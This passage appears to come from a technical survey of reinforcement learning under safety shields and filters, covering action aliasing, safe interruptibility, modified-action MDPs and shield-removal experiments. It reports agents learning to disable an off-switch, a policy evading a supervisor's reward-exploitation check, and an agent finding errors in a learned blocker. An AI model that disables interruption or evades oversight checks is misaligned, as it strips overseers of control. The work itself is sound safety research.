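A filter that sends the robot the long way and a filter that makes it wait both satisfy the definition of a perfect filter, so the theorem applies to both, and both lead to the same optimal executed behavior. But when the filters are removed, the robot trained with one crosses the yard on every second delivery, while the robot trained with the other crosses it on one in a thousand.

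Even the second robot has learned only that proposing the shortcut is as useless as waiting. If the long way closes, it scores those two proposals equally, so without the filter it takes the shortcut half the time.

Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that accepts a ranked list of actions and executes the first safe one, so the agent itself chooses the substitute for an unsafe action. This helps performance, but an agent with a good second choice loses nothing by ranking an unsafe action first.

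All these calculations assign the reward to the proposed action. A learner that assigns it only to the executed action does not reinforce the shortcut in this way. However, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies trained without feedback on blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraints. A penalty for corrected proposals would break the tie directly.

### Continuous actions and the flat critic

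When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or speeds, a filter can map infinitely many proposals to one action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that when a filter substitutes the nearest safe action, unsafe proposals that lie straight out from the same point on the safe set's boundary all lead to the same next state and reward. A perfectly accurate critic's value estimate therefore doesn't change in that direction.

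If a filter caps the delivery robot's speed at 2 meters per second, proposals of 2.5, 3 and 5 all become 2 and earn the same reward. Suppose the best speed is 1.5. A policy that proposes 3 gets no gradient toward 1.5, because lowering its proposal slightly doesn't change the reward, so it keeps proposing 3 and the robot keeps driving at 2.

Markgraf and colleagues show the effect for a single state of a simulated quadrotor balancing task. They trained a critic on random actions, then updated a policy 50 times to increase the critic's estimates. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With a filter in the environment, the policy never proposed a safe action, and even the corrected action was not the best one.

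This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which shows that a good policy exists and that an algorithm with a convergence guarantee will find it. A policy that follows the local slope of a flat critic has no such guarantee. It can get stuck on an unsafe proposal, which makes the filtered behavior worse too.

Markgraf and colleagues show that training can't get around the flat region by treating the filter as the last layer of the policy network and computing gradients through it. Moving a proposal straight toward the boundary doesn't change the executed action, so the derivative in that direction is zero. The problem is worse with filters that switch to a fixed fallback action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that while such a filter is intervening, the executed action doesn't depend on the policy at all.

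The imperfections of real critics may help. A neural network fitted to nearby safe actions can slope a little beyond the boundary, and Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence trouble in benchmarks on four tasks when they treated the filter as part of the environment. But nothing ensures that an accidental slope points back toward safe actions. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that aliasing can lead critics to overvalue unsafe proposals. Their SAC policy, trained behind a filter, collided in 98.3% of episodes when run without the filter.

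### Learning to work with a filter that stays on

None of this is a defect if the filter stays on permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* takes that approach with four-legged robots that play a touchdown game. Each robot tries to reach a line before its opponent, and it loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the playing policy with the filter as part of the environment. The policy receives no information about the filter, and the reward has no term for overrides.

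For comparison, they trained four other policies without the filter and tested each with and without it. One was trained with episodes that ended at a violation, one with a fixed penalty, one with constrained policy optimization (CPO, which enforces a cost budget at each update), and one with a Lagrangian multiplier. The table gives results from a version of the game in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

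| Training | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter on | Games without violation, no filter | Games without violation, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| With the filter | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of three of the four baselines, in one case by 22 points. In the symmetric version of the game, adding it changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, and the policy trained with the filter still won far more often than any other. According to the researchers, the baselines keep proposing unsafe actions and play worse because the filter keeps interrupting them, whereas the policy trained with the filter has learned to work with it.

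This kind of cooperation is consistent with the indifference argument. An interruption that slows the robot down can make it lose the game, so the ordinary reward discourages the proposals that cause it, just as it discouraged the delivery robot from proposing a shortcut that only made it wait. If an override doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the reward doesn't discourage the proposal that triggered it. The evidence for cooperation is indirect, since the comparison reports wins and violations but not how often the filter intervened.

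The policy trained with the filter in this experiment still committed a violation in about 12% of the attack-and-defense games. In physical trials against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in eight of ten as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

*FAITH* (2026) applies the same approach to robots with many joints. It trains the task policy through a filter that remains in place at deployment, and it leaves safety out of the task reward so that the policy is not trained on conflicting safety and performance objectives. As a result, training discourages an unsafe proposal only when the filter's correction interferes with the task.

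## Whether the learner ignores or anticipates the block

The filtered robot learned to propose the shortcut because training credited that proposal with the reward for going the long way. If training instead credits the action the robot executed, the result depends on the learning rule. Some rules produce a policy that acts as if nothing will ever block it, while others produce one that anticipates the block and either complies with it or disables it.

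### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going out therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its designer considers the outdoor job more important.

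Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. During the interruption, the agent follows a fixed substitute policy, such as stopping, and the learning rule records the actions the agent actually took. They proved that Q-learning then has the property they wanted. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, lacks it, but a small change to its update rule adds it.

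An agent is "safely interruptible" if a human can step in without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. This property is useful for a shutdown button, but it is the opposite of internalizing a limit. A delivery robot that learns as if its shield didn't exist will propose a shortcut that the shield blocks, because the shortcut is the best action without the shield.

### The modified-action MDP

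Langlois and Everitt extended the idea to any mechanism that changes what the agent does. Their modified-action MDP, or MAMDP, is an ordinary MDP plus a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. With no block, P_A(a | π, s) is simply π(a | s). For the delivery robot behind a shield that substitutes the long way,

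P_A(shortcut | π, door) = 0

P_A(long way | π, door) = π(long way | door) + π(shortcut | door)

The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network's internal activity before letting it act. It can describe damaged motors and exploration noise too.

In an ordinary MDP, the usual definitions of the best policy agree. In a MAMDP they can disagree. Suppose the agent executes A in state S, receives reward R and reaches state S′. Three of the methods that Langlois and Everitt study then make the same update,

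Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γV′ − Q(S, A) ]

and differ only in V′, the estimate of future reward from S′. A fourth method, direct reward maximization, has no such update. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most.

| Method | V′ | Blocks the final policy allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest Q(S′, a′) over all actions | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(S′, A′), with A′ drawn from the policy | None |
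| Empirical Sarsa | Q(S′, A′), with A′ the action executed next | Future ones |
| Direct reward maximization | Not used | Present and future ones |

Q-learning takes its maximum over all actions, including those the shield would block. P_A doesn't appear in the equation that Q-learning's final values satisfy, so those values are the same as they would be without the block. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy before any correction. As the policy settles on the actions with the highest values, the value of the drawn action approaches Q-learning's maximum, and the two methods end up with the same values.

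Empirical Sarsa updates its values using the action that the system executes next, so Q(s, a) is the value of executing a now and continuing under the block afterwards. The values therefore include the effect of later blocks, but the policy does not account for a block on the present action because it picks the highest-valued action as if it were certain to be executed.

Predicting how a learner treats a block requires knowing which next action, if any, enters its update. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had explained differences between learners by whether they learn off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy yet converges to the same policy as off-policy Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and direct reward maximization are also both on-policy, but they treat a present block differently.

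### A robot with two decisions

The delivery robot's single decision can't separate Q-learning from the two kinds of Sarsa, because there is no next state and V′ is always zero. We therefore add an earlier choice between two gates. The west gate leads to an unshielded public road, where a delivery earns 5. The east gate leads to the depot door, where the robot has its usual choice of shortcut, long way or waiting. The shield there catches 99 of every 100 attempts at the shortcut and makes the robot wait instead. With no discounting, the methods settle on the following policies.

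| | Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Direct reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the east gate | 10 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Gate chosen | East | West | East |
| Proposal at the door | Shortcut | Shortcut | Long way |
| Average reward | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |

Q-learning values the east gate at 10, the full reward for the shortcut. The robot goes there, proposes the shortcut every time, and spends 99% of its deliveries waiting. Empirical Sarsa learns that going east usually ends in waiting, so its robot goes west. Only direct reward maximization finds the best policy, which is to go east and take the long way.

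A removal test that started at the gates would find no violations by the empirical Sarsa robot, because the robot never goes near the yard. If the test started at the depot door, the robot would cross every time.

The reward maximizer proposes the long way because it would lose that route's reward of 6 if the shield made it wait. If the shield substituted the long way instead, proposing the shortcut would earn 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.04 on average, slightly more than 6, so the reward maximizer would propose the shortcut too.

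Q-learning's poor result here reflects a general problem. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies algorithms that advise a human, who follows the advice with some probability and otherwise keeps to an existing routine. It shows that if the algorithm assumes the human always follows its advice, even rare deviations can make the results arbitrarily bad.

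### The shield prevents the experience the theorem needs

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if no actions were blocked, provided values are stored in a table and step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Both virtual and empirical Sarsa also need a policy that gradually stops exploring. Empirical Sarsa also requires a stable solution, and the paper constructs a case where none exists.

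All these convergence results require training to execute every action in every state infinitely often, not just propose it. An agent that sometimes picks actions at random will keep proposing the shortcut, but a perfect shield blocks those proposals too, so the requirement can't be met.

The original robot makes a single decision. When the shield substitutes the long way, training credits the long way because that is the action executed. The estimates for the long way and waiting converge to 6 and 0.

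| Shield | Shortcut's initial value | Shortcut's value after training | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | Long way |
| Perfect | 20 | 20 | Shortcut every time |
| Leaky | 0 or 20 | 10 | Shortcut every time |

Starting at 20 is reasonable because programmers often set initial values high so that the agent tries everything at least once. A few tries usually correct the optimism, but here the shield prevents them. The two robots behave identically while the perfect shield is on. Without it, one never crosses the yard and the other always does, as would any robot with an initial value above 6. Neither robot has learned anything about the yard, so the one that never crosses would pass a removal test only because of the initial value the programmer chose.

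A leaky shield lets the learner experience an action that a perfect shield would always block. Suppose the shield fails to block 1% of attempts, the shortcut's value starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the robot picks at random on a tenth of its deliveries. At first, the robot proposes the shortcut on one delivery in 30 and gets through on one in 3,000. After about 27,000 deliveries, the ninth crossing raises the shortcut's value above 6. From then on, the robot proposes the shortcut on 93% of deliveries and crosses the yard 28 times as often as before, although the shield hasn't changed.

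Orseau and Armstrong recognized that interrupting the learner every time can prevent convergence. They therefore skip some interruptions at random, with a probability that falls toward zero but never reaches it. One schedule that meets the conditions of their proof skips an interruption with probability proportional to 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. If the constant is 1, that is about 3% on the thousandth visit and 0.1% on the millionth. A robot that kept proposing the shortcut would cross the yard about 2,000 times in its first million deliveries. This might be acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but hardly if it could hit pedestrians.

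### Neural networks, policy gradients and memory

In a neural network, training on other actions changes the blocked action's value, because they share weights. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, note that an agent trained only on safe experience has no explicit signal in its Q-values about what is unsafe. Their method therefore gets its safety limit from a policy already believed to be safe, combining the Q-values with that policy by weighting each action by its probability under it. An action the safe policy never takes gets probability zero, however high its estimated value.

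An arbitrary value can also affect earlier decisions. If the two-decision robot had a perfect shield and an initial value of 20 for the shortcut, Q-learning would value the east gate at 20 too. *RECREG* (2026) avoids this by taking the maximum only over actions that meet a safety threshold, and proves that the values then converge to the best achievable under that restriction. The east gate would then be valued at 6, the reward for the long way.

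The theory is less developed for policy-gradient methods, which train many of the agents discussed so far. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaves differently from the other methods they analyze, and they leave a precise description to future work. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

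An override could still change the later behavior of a policy with a memory, even if training made the policy's values independent of the block. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the MAMDP to drones that cannot observe everything around them and rely on a network that summarizes past observations. When a pilot or safety system takes over, that summary keeps updating on maneuvers the policy didn't choose. In simulation, interruptions raised the risk of a collision after the policy regained control. The best of three redesigned networks, all given information about the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74%.

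### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built two small grid worlds that show the difference between ignoring a block and anticipating it. In both, the learner receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step.

In the off-switch world, the route to the goal passes through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays there, losing a point per step, until the episode reaches its 100-step limit. The agent can first step on a button that disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nobody interrupts, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. Since an interrupted episode earns −100, the direct route averages −29. Pressing the button therefore earns much more on average, but the designers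 want the agent not to press it.

In the whisky world, a flask on the way to the goal gives 5 extra points. Drinking it replaces 90% of the agent's later actions with random ones, so the agent takes much longer to reach the goal. The desired behavior is to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained tabular agents on the off-switch world and on a smaller version of the whisky world.

| Method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
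|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximization | Yes | No |

No method both left the off switch alone and avoided the drink. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave the switch alone because they compute values as if the supervisor won't stop them, and they drink because they compute values as if they will walk straight to the goal afterwards. The methods that account for the random stumbling also account for the interruption, and they disable it. The virtual Sarsa result for the off switch is less certain than the others because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed step size they used there is the likely cause.

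Leike and colleagues had earlier found the same difference with neural networks. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, did not. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of it with a Sarsa update avoided it.

Two details of that experiment support the view that the update rule matters more than whether an algorithm is labelled on-policy. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed its code to record the action executed during an interruption instead of the one proposed. They also had to make Rainbow learn from one step of reward at a time. When it summed three steps of actual reward before using its estimates, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those steps included some of the random stumbling.

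A good result in the off-switch world doesn't by itself show that an agent is indifferent to interruption. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these worlds to language models without further training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible on the hidden measure of safe interruptibility, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose.

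### Choosing what the agent anticipates

A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both worlds by choosing which action to record. If training records the proposed action after the agent drinks, the random moves count as part of the environment, and Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. Recording the executed action at the off switch would still leave the agent indifferent to interruption. For a shield, recording the proposed action gives the filtered problem of the previous section. This choice is available only when the block depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who judges the policy by its behavior in other states.

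Langlois and Everitt also tested such a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task for real, which earns 2, and doing it in simulation, which earns nothing. In either case it can exploit a flaw in the reward to gain 1 more. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor checks the policy for signs of exploitation and, if it finds any, aborts the task, which gives the agent a reward of −3.

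Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it, and earned close to −3. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation, where it exploited the flaw and earned close to 1. An evolution strategy, which maximizes reward directly, earned the most by finding a policy that the check failed to catch. Doing the real task without exploiting it would have earned close to 2, so anticipating the supervisor improved empirical Sarsa's reward without making it comply. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

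Blockers trained from data have weaknesses too. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues report that an agent found errors in a blocker trained to imitate a human overseer.

Anticipation can also produce a policy that stays within the limit but does nothing useful. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander under an overseer who intervened when it descended too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The delivery robot could satisfy the same objective by waiting at the door forever. Pronovost and colleagues got the lander to land by also keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that contained some knowledge of the task.

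## Switching the shield off: what trained policies did

In theory, the delivery robot can have almost any crossing rate after shielded training, depending on the substitute action, the learning rule and even the initial values. Experimental results on larger tasks also conflict. When the shield was removed, agents trained with it did worse than agents trained without one in a two-player Snake game, but better in a set of grid worlds.

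### Snake: shield-trained agents crashed more

In the Snake experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shield-trained agent won 698 unshielded games, compared with 870 for the control. The experiment also included two groups of agents penalized for blocked actions.

A snake moves along corridors and picks a direction at each crossing. The shield applies a risk threshold to each direction, like the shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, but looks only 15 steps ahead. The strict version blocks directions with a collision risk above 1%, and the permissive version blocks those with a risk above 50%.

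All the agents trained for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values. The reward was 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. The penalized agents also received −100 for each action the shield blocked. The learner applied this penalty to the blocked action's Q-value, even though the snake never took that action.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off |
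|---|---|---|---|
| No shield (control) | 870 | 913 | 78 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39 |
| Strict shield, blocked actions penalized | 776 | 919 | 60 |
| Permissive shield, blocked actions penalized | 741 | 925 | 45 |

The tests with the shield on used the strict version, under which the agent lost only when its opponent finished its own apples first, so the drop in wins after the shield was removed is roughly the number of games lost to collisions. That drop was 143 games for the penalized agents with the strict shield, 184 for those with the permissive shield, 43 for the control and 208 for the plain shield-trained agent. Even the better penalty made up less than half of the 172-game gap between the plain shield-trained agent and the control.

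Luck in individual games can't explain a gap that large over 1,000 games. But Könighofer and colleagues report one result per training method, with no spread across random seeds, so retraining might produce a noticeably different gap.

Training rewards would have misled a developer. All three shielded groups earned more reward than the control during training because the shield kept them from losing games through collisions.

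Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties didn't close the gap because they come too early. The control loses 100 points when it crashes, whereas a penalized agent loses them for an action that might lead to a crash several moves later. The size of the penalty also doesn't reflect the risk. An action with a 2% chance of losing the game reduces an unshielded agent's score by 2 points on average, but the strict shield deducts 100 points for it, the same as for an action that is almost certainly fatal.

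The results at the two thresholds fit this explanation poorly. The permissive shield did worse, even though it penalizes only actions that are more likely than not to end in a crash, so its penalties should teach the limit better. This may be because the strict shield blocks more actions and so gives the agent more penalties to learn from, but the paper doesn't report how many penalties each agent received.

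Policies also learned more from the strict shield in a second version of the game, where the rewards made the snake more cautious. It earned 30 for an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, lost 100 for a loss or tie, and got nothing for cutting off its opponent, so it learned to keep its distance. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training, ran the current policy for 1,000 games without a shield and counted the losses caused by collisions. Unshielded training generally led to fewer collisions than shielded training. Policies trained with the plain shield or the penalized permissive shield did not learn the limit, while training with the penalized strict shield reduced collisions considerably.

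The control's advantage was even clearer in the same repeated tests on the risk-taking snake, so an unlucky choice of when to stop training probably doesn't explain the final scores.

### Grid worlds: shield-trained agents did better than the control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result in six tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. In another, it must reach a door before a faster robot catches it.

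The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what the agent has seen and done. It masks any action that could leave the agent unable to be certain of avoiding danger and reaching the goal.

The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE. One group had the shield throughout and another never had it. Two more groups lost it after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield was active fell from 1 to 0. Both of these groups kept learning after the shield's removal began.

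| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption labels these numbers as violations per episode but also gives a maximum of one violation per agent per episode, so they must be total counts, averaged over the six tasks. On that reading, the control committed a violation in 63% of its 5,000 training episodes.

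The counts after training are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the length of the test that produced them. The researchers evaluated each agent on 10 episodes after every 100 episodes of training, but those 500 episodes are too few to contain 1,023 violations, so the counts must come from a longer test. If every group had the same test, agents whose shield was suddenly removed still committed half as many violations as agents that never had one.

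The training counts also need adjusting, because the group whose shield was removed suddenly trained with it for the first 1,000 episodes. Its 1,867 violations came in the other 4,000, a rate of 47%. The control would have had 2,153 violations in its last 4,000 episodes even if it had committed one in each of its first 1,000. The group that started with a shield was therefore safer over the same stretch of training.

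Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly. When a shield is sometimes inactive, the agent can try forbidden actions and learn from the results. This was harmful for the delivery robot, which discovered that the shortcut gives a reward of 10. In most of the grid tasks, forbidden actions can lead to a large loss, so the agent learns to avoid them.

The 27 violations during training are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many episodes the shield took to fade. If the shield still blocked most forbidden actions late in training, the agent had few chances to violate the limit. The count of 5 violations after training is better evidence that the agent had learned the limit, if the shield was completely off by then.

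### Why the two experiments conflict

The plain shields in both experiments blocked the agent's forbidden actions and gave it no feedback about them, so the conflict must come from a difference elsewhere in the two designs.

The most obvious difference between the studies is whether the agents kept learning after the shield was removed. Könighofer and colleagues tested policies that had stopped learning, whereas Carr and colleagues' agents had up to 4,000 more episodes to learn from their mistakes.

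The masked delivery robot's logits had reached 0 for the shortcut, 3 for the long way and −3 for waiting. Without the mask, it takes the shortcut across the yard on 4.7% of deliveries. Training then continues without the mask, using the exact gradient and a step size of 0.1.

| Reward for the shortcut | Crossing rate at removal | Crossing rate after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 50% after about 35 updates |
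| −10 (10 minus a penalty of 20) | 4.7% | 1% after about 25 updates |

Testing a policy as soon as the shield is removed gives the same result in both cases, while testing it after further training mostly shows whether the reward favors the shortcut.

The grid-world counts are consistent with this. The group whose shield was removed abruptly committed violations in almost half of its remaining training episodes, so its policy was far from safe when the shield came off. If the test after training covered about as many episodes as training did, the rate later fell to roughly 10%, and the agents learned much of their final safety without the shield. The paper doesn't report violations for policies frozen at episode 1,000, which would have shown what the policies had learned with the shield on.

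Later learning can't be the whole explanation, however, because the control trained for 5,000 unshielded episodes and still did worse. It probably did worse because it seldom found the reward. In the task with the faster robot, an agent acting at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. In the maze, a random unshielded agent crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a random shielded one reached the exit after about 47. A shielded agent therefore has more successful episodes early on, and it can keep using what it learned from them after the shield is removed.

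Snake gives a reward for every apple, and the control became a strong player without a shield, so a shield could help less there. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the whole grid, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield. This suggests that the control's weakness came from the difficulty of the original tasks. The paper reports no removal test with the whole grid visible, so it leaves open whether shielded training would still help in that setting after the shield is removed.

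The third possible explanation, whether the reward punished violations, doesn't obviously account for why the results point in opposite directions, because violations were usually a bad choice in both experiments. In Snake, losing a game carried a penalty of 100. Four of the six grid tasks also had explicit penalties, such as −1,000 for stepping into a trap. The descriptions of the other two list no penalty, though an agent that failed in those tasks missed the 10 points for reaching its goal. The published counts average over all six tasks, so they don't show whether the two without a listed penalty turned out differently.

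One of those two tasks comes close to the delivery robot's dilemma. A rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and the shield makes it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise be stranded. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the unshielded rover scored higher than the shielded one because it risked heading for the goal without recharging. If the shielded rover kept training after the shield was removed, it would presumably learn to take the same risk.

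### Two ways to fail without a filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also compared filtered agents with never-filtered ones, using PPO to train a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path. The drone could earn up to 1 point per time step, or 250 per flight. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave it. The reward therefore favored violations, as it does for the delivery robot.

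With the filter off, an agent trained without it and with no penalty for violations scored 222, while two agents trained with the filter and a light correction penalty scored 11 and 31. A drone would score 11 by staying 1.25 meters from its target for the whole flight. With the filter on, those two agents scored 213 and 214, so they apparently relied on it for basic flying as well as for staying inside the limit.

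Agents trained with much heavier correction penalties avoided this collapse, scoring 211 and 202 without the filter. All the agents, whether or not they had trained with the filter, broke the constraints once it was off, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations.

The multi-robot experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues (November 2026) shows a different kind of failure, in which the policy learned the task well but did not learn to avoid collisions. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. With the filter off, the SAC policy that collided in 98.3% of episodes still got every robot to its goal.

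The reward in this experiment did include a penalty of 30 for hitting an obstacle or another robot. But the filter prevented every collision during training, so the penalty never applied and the agent couldn't learn from it.

The SAC learner also credited the proposed action with the outcome of the corrected one. Such a learner may have little basis for preferring one action to another. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run, on a task where a cart balances a pole, that stalled after the filter had mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single executed action. The critic's value estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

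Gadipudi and colleagues then switched the learner to implicit Q-learning (IQL), keeping the same filter and task. IQL learns only from executed actions and trains the policy to copy the ones that turned out well. Without the filter, the IQL policy collided in 8.0% of episodes, far fewer than the SAC policy did.

That improvement disappeared when the researchers ran the same policies with 16 robots instead of three. Both the SAC and IQL policies collided in every episode. The researchers argue that filtered training never produces crowded scenes in which robots are about to collide, so the policies had not learned how to get out of them.

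They addressed this by creating such scenes artificially. During training, a program generates scenes with robots close to obstacles or each other, computes the filter's action for each robot, and trains the policy to copy it. No robot has to act out these scenes, so training stays free of collisions.

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
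|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC plus copying the filter | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL plus copying the filter | 0% | 7.0% |

The paper also proves how closely the policy has to match the filter in a simpler model, where the policy sets each robot's velocity directly. The filter limits how fast a robot may approach an obstacle, and the permitted speed shrinks as the robot gets closer. Let ν be the amount by which the policy exceeds that speed, ρ the safety margin around the obstacle, and α the number that sets how quickly the permitted speed shrinks. A robot that starts outside the margin never hits the obstacle if, at every step,

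ν < αρ

In the experiments, α was 3 per second and ρ was 0.075 meters, so the policy could exceed the filter's limit by up to 0.225 meters per second without causing a collision. Small errors don't add up over time, because the filter's rule leaves room to recover at each step. A policy can therefore internalize a limit imperfectly and still be safe without the filter if its errors stay below this bound.

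The experiment had no control agent that never used the filter, so the 98.3% is hard to interpret. Reaching a goal added at least 300 points and a collision subtracted 30, so an ordinary SAC agent might also have learned a policy that sometimes collides.

### A policy can become unsafe when only the environment changes

The failure with 16 robots happened after the researchers had both removed the filter and added robots. An earlier experiment shows that a change in the test conditions alone can cause a failure.

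Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to move a cart slowly to the right while keeping the pole on top within 0.15 radians of vertical. The policy trained without a shield on runs of 200 steps and was perfectly safe in 100 test runs of the same length. When Bastani let the runs continue for 1,000 steps and changed nothing else, the policy's safety score fell to essentially zero.

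The paper defines this score as the share of visited states that are safe. The result doesn't seem to fit that definition, because the first 200 steps of a longer run should be as safe as before, which would keep the score at 20% or more. The score may instead be the share of runs that stayed safe throughout. Either way, the policy had learned behavior that was safe for the length of a training episode but failed later in a longer run. For example, it might have let the pole lean slightly further at each step.

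This policy was trained without a shield, so dependence on a shield can't explain its failure. If a shield-trained policy had failed the same way after its shield was removed, an experimenter could easily have blamed the shield. A control agent guards against that mistake only if it is tested under the same changed conditions.

With Bastani's shield left on, the cart and pole stayed safe in all the 1,000-step runs. Like the rollout-based filter for the simulated car, this shield checks each proposed action by simulation and switches to a backup controller when necessary. It coped with the change because the check starts from the current state and doesn't depend on how long training runs lasted.

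Removing the action mask in microRTS hurt policies more on larger maps. A policy that passes a removal test on one map or for 200 steps may fail on another map or at step 300, so the test needs to vary conditions such as map and run length as well as the shield.

### Differences that no experiment has isolated

None of these experiments compares a frozen policy with one that keeps learning after removal in the same task. A researcher could do this with little extra work by saving a copy of the policy at removal, testing the copy for 1,000 episodes and letting the original continue training. Running that comparison in both Snake and the grid worlds would show how much of the conflict comes from later learning.

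The effect of sparse reward is also untested. Carr and colleagues tried denser rewards that guide the agent toward its goal, which sped up early learning but could harm final performance. They don't report removing the shield in those runs. If shielded training helps mainly by letting the agent find a rare reward, its advantage after the shield is removed should shrink as the reward becomes more frequent.

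The effect of crediting the executed action is confounded with other changes. When Gadipudi and colleagues switched from SAC to IQL, they changed which action was credited, but they also made the policy copy recorded actions instead of searching for the action with the highest estimated value. Either change could account for the drop from 98.3% to 8.0%.

The drone experiment has a similar problem. The agents that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with the filter and tested without it had also been penalized for corrections and had started every training episode from a state the filter had certified as safe. Neither was true of the agents trained without the filter. The safe starts may have contributed to the collapse, because they kept the filtered agents from practicing recovery from bad positions.

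The delivery robot example raises the question of whether a policy whose violations were blocked during training keeps to a limit when breaking it yields more reward. This has barely been tested against a matching control. In Snake and most of the grid tasks, the reward already favored avoiding violations. The drone's reward did favor breaking the limit, but the lightly penalized agents flew so badly without the filter that it is hard to tell from their violations whether they had learned the limit.

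## Charging the agent for corrections so that it learns the limit

A filtered delivery robot proposes the shortcut half the time because it earns the same reward for proposing the shortcut as for proposing the long way. The main remedy is to keep the filter on throughout training and deduct reward whenever the filter changes an action. The robot still never crosses the yard, but it now earns less reward when it proposes the shortcut.

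Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the general form as

r′ = r − α P(proposed action, executed action)

Here r is the reward for the executed action, P is a penalty that is zero when the two actions match, and α is the penalty's weight. If each correction subtracts 1 from the reward, proposing the shortcut earns 5 and proposing the long way still earns 6.

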